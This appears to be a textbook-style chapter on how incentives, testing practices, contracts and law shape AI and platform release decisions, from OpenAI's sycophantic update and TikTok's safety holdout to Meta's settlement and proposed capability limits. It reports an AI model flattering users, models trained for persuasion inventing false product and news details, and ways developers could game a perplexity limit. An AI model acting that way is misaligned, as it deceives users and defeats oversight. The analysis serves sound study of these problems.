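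Lambert blames the model's flattery on a simple error in training and testing. Some respected people in the field suspected instead that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep people using it, and withdrew it only because of the outcry. Lambert rejects this. People who train model behaviour at several companies told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retaining users at all, and heavier use also costs OpenAI money. But Lambert accepts that companies are under growing pressure to retain users, and that ChatGPT's huge audience is its biggest advantage.

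Lambert is probably right about the trainers' intentions, although the evidence comes from private conversations with people who had reason to defend their work. But their intentions mattered less than the measures OpenAI used. Its A/B tests looked partly at usage patterns, and its managers launched the update because of good signals from users. A company that decides this way can end up favouring flattery even if nobody there wants it to.

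### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, and to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

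Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes. The commitment to block launches matters more and is much harder to check, because a version that OpenAI never releases usually leaves no public trace. In its account of the incident, OpenAI gave no example of a launch that its existing blocking tests had stopped. Without such examples, the public can't tell whether a developer's models are good enough to pass every time or its pass marks are too low.

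There are documented cases elsewhere of organisations abandoning or changing a system. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after its live pilot, but the city is a public body and had opened its files to journalists. Moonshot changed what went into Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its stated limit on hacking ability, but the company both wrote the limit and judged whether the model stayed within it.

### TikTok's control group

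An A/B test can continue after a launch. The company gives the new version to nearly everyone and keeps a *holdout*, a control group that stays on the old one. Holdouts are standard practice because comparing use before and after a launch can mislead. If people spend less time on an app in September, the cause may be the new feature or the start of the school year. The school year affects both groups, so the difference between them shows the effect of the feature. A long holdout can also detect slow effects, such as people losing interest.

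In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to break up long runs of potentially harmful videos. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, which summarises an August 2026 Bloomberg report, the company left 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

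The details come from a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after Bloomberg's journalists asked about the safety of teenagers, and had to hand over in a lawsuit. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that TikTok's software randomly selected a 16-year-old from New York for the control group in January 2022, and that the teenager died by suicide the following month. TikTok's staff reviewed the 7,563 videos the account had received in the final two weeks. They found that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles that did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10 per cent did break them. TikTok wrote in the document that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

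These figures show what the control group could receive, but we can't tell from them whether the newer feed would have saved the boy's life. TikTok needed to change the algorithm because most of the videos were permitted, and removing only those that broke the rules would have left them in place.

TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. The company said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that it ran tests in which some users keep the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

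That denial is reasonable at the start of a test, when nobody knows whether a new measure works. A filter might miss harmful videos or hide ones that help people, and a company that never tests its safety measures can't tell which ones protect anyone. Even the senators who called the experiment "depraved" conceded, in a letter published by the US Senate (2026), that testing for effectiveness is common practice. The denial becomes less convincing as the months pass. If the change worked, the control group had less protection for up to a year, and if it didn't, TikTok should not have presented it to everyone else as a protection.

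The senators objected mainly to what TikTok measured. The document described the decision about how many users to include as "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to tell how the change affected the number of daily users. A company has no reason to measure the effect on engagement unless it intends to act on the result. The senators asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because it reduced engagement. They also asked for any results on how many harmful videos each group received, which TikTok could have measured using the same two groups.

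### How large a control group needs to be

The document itself recommended a control group of less than 1 per cent and a test of seven days. A rough calculation shows how much precision a smaller group would have cost. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether someone opens the app on a given day, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

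where p is the share of people who open the app and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose 60 per cent of 150 million users open it each day, which makes 90 million daily users.

| Size of control group | People in it | Margin of error, in daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | ± 39,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | ± 118,000 |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | ± 372,000 |

Cutting the group to a hundredth of its size makes the result only about ten times less precise. Even the smallest group would be large enough to detect a 0.5 per cent fall in daily users, or 450,000 people. Larger groups are useful for measures that vary more from person to person, such as advertising revenue, and for rare events, including rare harms. But 15 million people is far more than TikTok would have needed to learn whether the safer feed drove many users away.

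Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blogger's comment on the story, calls the 90–10 split odd because a company trying out an uncertain feature would normally start with a small group. It suggests that TikTok had already chosen the change and was checking its downsides.

Who is in the test group matters as much as its size. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but didn't know about the test, told Bloomberg that A/B tests are common but this one was flawed. The former leader thought the group was too large and that the company should have excluded minors and kept the protection for content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not respond directly to those points. If it had excluded minors, the company would have learned less about how the change affected them, but it could have given them all the safer feed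 and studied adults.

New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok went further in 2023, when it tested Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting a user's recommendations (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the state's lawsuit, thousands of users, including children, turned the tool on, but for some of them nothing changed. TikTok allegedly compared the groups' time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

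If the allegation is true, this is harder to defend than the holdout. People in the holdout kept the feed they already had, while these users had asked for a change and believed they had got it. Someone who thinks the tool has failed may also stop looking for other help. TikTok could have learned much of what it wanted by offering the tool to some users later than others, without misleading anyone.

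### Release in stages in Utah

A developer can also release a system gradually, with more checking at the start. Utah has made this a condition of letting AI prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews routine prescriptions under relaxed rules. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes and depression, and that physicians check the software's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes a stricter first stage, with 250 renewals checked in each class of drug, followed by checks on a random sample of about 10 per cent.

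On 5 October 2026 Utah began a second pilot, in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages of physician review that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. A new prescription requires more judgement than a renewal, but the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake should usually do less harm.

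The number of patients in each stage determines which errors the physicians are likely to find. If they see no serious error in 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate they would see none in 100 patients about one time in 20. After 500 patients with no serious error, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 200 has a 39 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 92 per cent chance among the first 500. The second stage is therefore more likely to reveal it, but in that stage the physician sees the prescription only after the patient has received it.

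These stages give the first patients in Utah more protection than later ones, whereas TikTok's test gave its control group less protection than everyone else. The conditions are also public, so a doctor who thinks 100 patients is too few can say so. Besides setting the number of patients, the state and the company need to agree how many errors should stop the pilot or send it back to full review, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

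### Letting outside evaluators in

A chatbot company can let outsiders watch how it tests its system, as two developers arranged in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

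OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic's arrangement seems to give one evaluator a broader view, which helps to find problems that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, for example, and an assessor who had agreed to examine only cyberattacks would have had no reason to look for it. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations with different methods, so one is more likely to catch what another misses. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal, because a warning published a month after a launch comes too late for the first users.

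Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, evaluators with only a right to publish cannot stop a release. With enough access, they could still establish whether a tester's doubts have ever held back a model with good scores, which the public has had to take on trust since May 2025.

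## How markets, contracts and law shape the choices

The managers who decide on a release also have targets to meet, rivals to watch, and contracts and laws to follow. These pressures can lead sensible people to release something none of them would have chosen freely. The pressure often starts with what their own company rewards.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how employers should pay people for jobs in which only some tasks are easy to measure. Economists had mostly studied jobs with a single task, where a bonus gets more of it done. In a job with several tasks, a bonus also changes how people divide their attention. Factory workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality, or neglect their machines. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill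 basic skills instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer sees a noisy measure of each result, x₁ and x₂, and pays

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates. The cost to the worker depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, because an hour is equally tiring whichever task fills it. If an hour of work adds one unit to either result, moving an hour from the second task to the first changes the worker's expected pay by α₁ − α₂. The worker will do both tasks only if the two rates are equal. When nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first draws effort away from the second.

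Without a bonus, the worker has no financial reason to favour either task and can divide their time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore show that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when one task is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses. This assumes that workers will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Suppose a product team at a video app divides its week between growth, which the company measures by daily users, and user safety, which it can't measure well. Let the value of the team's work be 10√g + 10√s, where g is the hours spent on growth and s the hours spent on safety. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before.

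| Pay | Hours on growth | Hours on safety | Value from growth | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 45 | 89 |
| Bonus for growth | 50 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

The bonus leads the team to work ten more hours but leaves the company worse off. The managers will probably think the bonus is working, because their weekly figures cover only growth, which has risen from 45 to 71.

Real teams would rarely abandon safety altogether, because people take pride in their work and worry about scandals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is also mainly theory, though it fits some familiar patterns, such as magazines paying freelancers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage. Facebook's refusal to launch fixes that reduced "meaningful social interactions" and TikTok's interest in how a safety measure affected daily users look like the same problem, although pay is only one possible reason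 for them.

The theory suggests several remedies. A company can weaken the bonus, especially when the competing tasks are hard to measure. It can also split the job between a growth team paid partly for growth and a safety team on a fixed salary. The safety team would then need the power to stop a launch, because the growth team would have even less reason than before to listen to it. Or the company can restrict what the growth team may do, for example by forbidding late-night notifications even if it can't measure the harm they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives" and observe that employers use them widely where performance is hard to assess.

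### When a rival will not hold back

A company that fixes its pay scheme may still lose money by showing restraint, because its users can leave. Suppose two video apps, A and B, each decide whether to set daily time limits for teenagers. If both do, each makes a profit of $100 million. An app without limits takes $20 million of business from a rival that has them, but loses $10 million through lawsuits and damaged trust. Each cell shows A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars.

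| | B sets limits | B sets no limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets limits** | 100, 100 | 80, 110 |
| **A sets no limits** | 110, 80 | 90, 90 |

If B sets limits, A earns $110 million without them and $100 million with them. If B sets none, A earns $90 million without limits and $80 million with them. Whatever B does, A makes $10 million more by not setting limits, and the same is true for B. Neither sets them, so each earns $90 million, although both would prefer the $100 million they would each earn if both set limits. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager at A could sincerely want limits and be right that the company would earn less by setting them alone.

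Whether that is a good excuse depends on what the apps would earn if both set limits. Suppose they would earn only 85 each, because teenagers would watch fewer advertisements. The companies would then prefer that neither set limits, and a promise to act once everyone else does would cost them nothing as long as nobody else acted. Outsiders usually can't tell which table describes a company's situation. Neither table includes the harm to teenagers, except where it leads to a lawsuit or reduces trust in the company.

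### Training models to win customers, votes and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models when developers train them to win this kind of competition. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses an ancient god's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training item, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 invented people with different biographies, who gave their thoughts on the messages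 and then picked one.

El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. The first trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. The second, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought. Each trained model then competed against its original version, so a model that had learned nothing would win half the time. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources and flagged deceptive or harmful ones, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of its flags.

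The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | What GPT-4o looked for | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
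| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both rose for both models. Of the ten combinations of model and measure, the only one that fell was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

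Some of the added falsehoods were small. One product description did not mention what a watch case was made of, but after training with text feedback the model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material". A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model put the number at 80 in its post. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory offers a plausible explanation. The training rewarded winning and did not measure truth, so the instruction to be truthful was like a manager asking workers to look after safety without rewarding them for it. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or the news article, so an invented detail could win votes without losing any.

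The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the training method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. "Sales" and "vote share" also measure how often the trained model beat the untrained one, not purchases or ballots. The largest figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, does come from a single model and method, and it amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred.

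The results for Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain, because the model became more deceptive and gained almost nothing. Under the simpler training method, its share of flagged pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, while it won almost exactly half of its contests.

El and Zou checked one result from their simulated audiences with real people, who preferred the text-feedback version of Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The training therefore made those descriptions more persuasive to humans, though false claims may not have caused this, since most of the descriptions contained none. The participants also only said which description made them more likely to buy. A real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it, write a bad review and shop elsewhere next time, and a regulator can fine the seller. A company that trained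 its models on sales after returns would count some of those costs, but lies that customers never discover would still be profitable.

### Meta's settlement with the states

A court can change how expensive it is for a company to show restraint in designing its products. In 2023 a group of American states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that it had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

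The settlement takes the form of a *consent judgment*, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
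- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised
- a response within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Meta must also work out which of its users are children or teenagers, and has a year to do so with a required level of accuracy, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Otherwise, a teenager could avoid all these limits by claiming to be 30.

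An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the attorneys general to act on the reports.

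Under the settlement, Meta is guaranteed to pay about $12 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on matching restrictions and comparable payments. Meta and the states gave different figures for the guaranteed part, from $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). The $18 billion total in headlines includes a separate agreement with Texas worth more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). California is guaranteed about $154 million a year and could get up to $2.2 billion in total, according to PPC Land.

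The judge questioned the lawyers about the agreement's details and approved it for 29 states the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Each of the other states must wait for its own judgment before Meta pays it.

### What the condition does to the rivals' choice

If Meta's rivals agree to similar terms, its daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and its night block lengthens to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The strictest protections therefore depend on companies that were not part of the case. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told Fortune (2026) that Meta was calling on TikTok and YouTube to make the same commitments.

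If Meta is app A in the earlier example, the judgment removes its option of having no limits, so only the top row of the table is left. B still earns more without limits (110) than with them (100), and that choice leaves Meta with 80. Meta's promise to pay more if B joins doesn't change B's profit in either case.

The promise instead changes the states' position. They now stand to gain $5 billion by bringing the rivals in, and they have a model agreement to offer them. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." Suppose that threat adds $20 million to the legal costs B expects if it sets no limits, and that joining would cost B and Meta $5 million each. The table leaves out Meta's guaranteed payment because it is the same in every row.

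| B's choice | B's profit | Meta's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, no added threat of a lawsuit | 110 | 80 |
| No limits, with $20 million in added legal costs | 90 | 80 |
| The same limits as Meta, with a payment | 95 | 95 |

B now earns more by joining. It will join whenever it expects holding out to cost more than $15 million, so the agreement works only if the states credibly threaten companies that have not signed.

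Meta gains $15 million when B joins, even after its extra payment, which is consistent with its public appeal to its rivals. If that payment were more than $20 million, Meta would do better with B staying out. The example ignores the tighter limits, which would reduce use at both companies. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) likewise suggests that the structure could benefit Meta, because it pushes rivals to adopt the same rules and leaves Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

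Critics of the settlement make a similar point about the recommendation business. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not deal with infinite scroll, in which a feed never ends. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law objected that it relies on parents and leaves in place default algorithms meant to keep children on the platforms. EPIC, a privacy organisation, wanted action on the data practices behind those algorithms. New Mexico did not join the settlement and had recently won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta. Its attorney general called the settlement weaker than the state's own approach.

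These objections seem right about the feed. The settlement limits how long teenagers can use it and lets them opt out, but Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement for the many who never change a default. But a two-hour limit doesn't require anyone to measure how harmful a post is, and an auditor can check it easily. The states chose the kind of restriction that, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, should be used when what matters is hard to measure.

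### A contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can also press a developer to loosen its limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use.

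Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can also shut a company out of work for military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case before it continued.

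Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. This is a serious argument because voters can't remove a software supplier as they can a government, and a commander can't stop in an emergency to ask a company what its terms mean.

Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A contract permitting "any lawful use" would allow that for as long as it remained legal, whereas a named exclusion stays in place until both sides agree to change it.

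The payoff table also applies here, because a supplier that refuses a term can lose the work to one that accepts it. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If all four suppliers had insisted on the same exclusions from the start, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace any one of them. Whether that would have been good depends on who should set such limits, and many people who share Amodei's worries would still prefer that Congress set them.

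### Duties of developers and deployers in the European Union

A law can put the same limit on every competitor at once. The European Union's AI Act also divides the work of complying between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. For example, if a bank buys software to score loan applicants, a use that the act classes as high-risk, the software's developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

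| | Developer of the scoring software | Bank that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks; check the training data; document and test the system | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Information | Give the bank instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions; tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them |
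| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, keep its logs and tell the developer about problems |

The bank takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on the software or substantially modifies it. A bank that builds its own model for its own use has both sets of duties. These rules make it harder for either company to blame the other when something goes wrong. The developer has to state how accurate the system is, but the act leaves the main choices open, including the decision threshold and how many good customers the bank may turn away to avoid one bad loan.

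As of December 2026, most of the duties in this table do not yet apply, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Other parts of the act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A chatbot's developer must also make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

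For a large firm, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a banned practice, it is €35 million or 7 per cent. How much a fine deters a company depends on its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. In the example of the two apps, setting no limits was worth an extra $10 million. A fine of $100 million would outweigh that advantage only if the chance of paying it were above 10 per cent. A huge fine from a regulator with a small staff may therefore deter less than a modest fine from a better-staffed one.

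Because of the postponement, a bank choosing a supplier this winter can't yet rely on the act to make the developer hand over its test results. The bank can still demand them in the contract. A large bank will probably get them, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### Shared limits on how capable AI becomes

Each developer of the most capable models may fear that slowing down would only give the lead to someone else. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

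*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably does what people intend) might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman would prefer that nobody built superintelligence if the only way to do so meant giving up human control of the future.

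An agreement of this kind needs a number that every laboratory can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

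perplexity = e^(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation and because, within the same family of models, lower perplexity has generally gone with greater ability.

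On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

A developer could do that by making the model less confident. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 50 per cent and its closest alternative 20 per cent. If the developer changes these figures to 40 and 25 per cent, perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5 and the model looks weaker, but a user who takes its first choice gets the same word. An inspector with access to the model could probably undo such a simple change. It would be harder to catch a developer who left the kind of text used in the test out of training. The laboratories would also have to agree on the test text, since a model can be good at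 predicting computer code and poor at predicting novels.

Kaplan's other objection is that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. Bonuses carry the same risk in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Restricting what people can measure moves effort to what they can't, and here the effort would go into a method that also teaches models to exploit flaws in their reward signals.

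A poor measure would weaken the agreement as well as the limit. In the two-firm table, A is willing to hold back only if it can see that B is doing the same. If A suspects that B's model is stronger than its reported perplexity suggests, A again faces the choice between 80 and 90. The agreement would also have to include developers outside the United States. Moonshot is close behind the leading laboratories, so if a pause bound only the American ones, they could lose their lead within a few months.

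A combination of measures would be harder to game than perplexity alone. Laboratories could add tests of the fully trained model's capabilities and the amount of computing used in each training stage, including reinforcement learning. Evaluators such as METR, who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could check the figures if the companies let them compare results across laboratories.

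## Behaviour nobody chose, and who answers for the outcome

A team can fully specify its objective, the penalty for each error and every constraint, and still not know how its system will behave, because many different models can meet the same specification. Training produces one of these models, and often nobody chooses which. This weakens the claim that human choices determine what a system does. It also lets people excuse harm the system does by saying that nobody chose it.

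### Models that tie on every test

Imagine that a hospital's nurses put a red sticker on the file of every patient who has stayed there before. Let a be 1 for a patient with an earlier stay and b be 1 for a patient with a sticker, so that a and b always match in the training records. Of the patients with no earlier stay, 10 per cent return within 30 days. Of those with one, 50 per cent do. The engineers train the model

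score = 0.1 + w₁a + w₂b

in which w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. Any two values that add up to 0.4 give patients with an earlier stay the right score, 0.5. All these models have the same loss, and they do equally well on records that the engineers held back for testing. Because a and b match, each training step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start. The software usually draws the starting values at random, using a number called the *seed*.

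The table shows the scores of patients with an earlier stay, at this hospital and at a second one that buys the model but uses no stickers.

| Starting values of w₁ and w₂ | Values after training | Score at the first hospital | Score at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the second hospital would flag all these patients if it received either of the first two models, and none if it received the third. No test on the first hospital's records could have revealed the difference.

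In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly from Google, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models' ordinary test scores stayed about the same, but their results on *stress tests* varied. Some stress tests compare a model's performance across groups of people. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from another instrument, or alter individual examples to see whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

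Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure. In a study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious marks. The ink helped to predict the labels, so any model trained for accuracy on those images would tend to use it, whatever the random seed. When a process is underspecified, a model without the fault may be just as accurate, and it is a matter of luck whether the team gets that model. D'Amour and colleagues also found that steering training towards the better model need not lower its ordinary test score.

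Choosing a seed is hardly a decision, since nobody can foresee how one seed will affect the model differently from another. But people do decide which tests to run and whether to train one model or ten. In the sticker example, an engineer who tested the model on a few dozen records from the second hospital would have found the fault in an afternoon.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

More recent work looks at all the models a team could have picked. Researchers call them the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set by comparison with a reference model, f₀, that is good enough to use. The set contains every available model f for which

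error of f ≤ error of f₀ + ε

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to ignore. If f₀ is wrong about 10 per cent of cases and ε is 1 percentage point, any model with an error of up to 11 per cent belongs to the set. Somebody has to choose ε, and the right value depends on the use.

Equally accurate models can disagree a great deal. Two models that each make 100 mistakes about the same 1,000 loan applicants will agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same people, but will disagree about 200 if their mistakes don't overlap. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes what Black, Raghavan and Solon have called a "crisis of justifiability". An applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one accepts can reasonably ask why the bank used the first, and the bank can't reply that accuracy required it.

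The same freedom can help a bank that wants to treat groups more equally. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches of the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models. In the earlier lending example, halving the gap in approval rates cost the bank 3 per cent of its profit. If a search finds an equally profitable model with a smaller gap, the bank can switch without losing profit, and the original model becomes harder to defend.

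The choice of training records can also make a decision arbitrary. *Self-consistency* is the probability that two models, trained the same way on different samples of the same size, make the same prediction about a person. If 90 per cent of the models would label a defendant high risk, two picked at random agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the models are evenly split, two agree only half the time, and the defendant's label depends on which records happened to be in the sample.

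Engineers can check for this without training a huge number of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models can give a good estimate of how much the predictions conflict, provided the engineers vary both the data and the settings. In one comparison, a small set closely approximated the result from about two million models.

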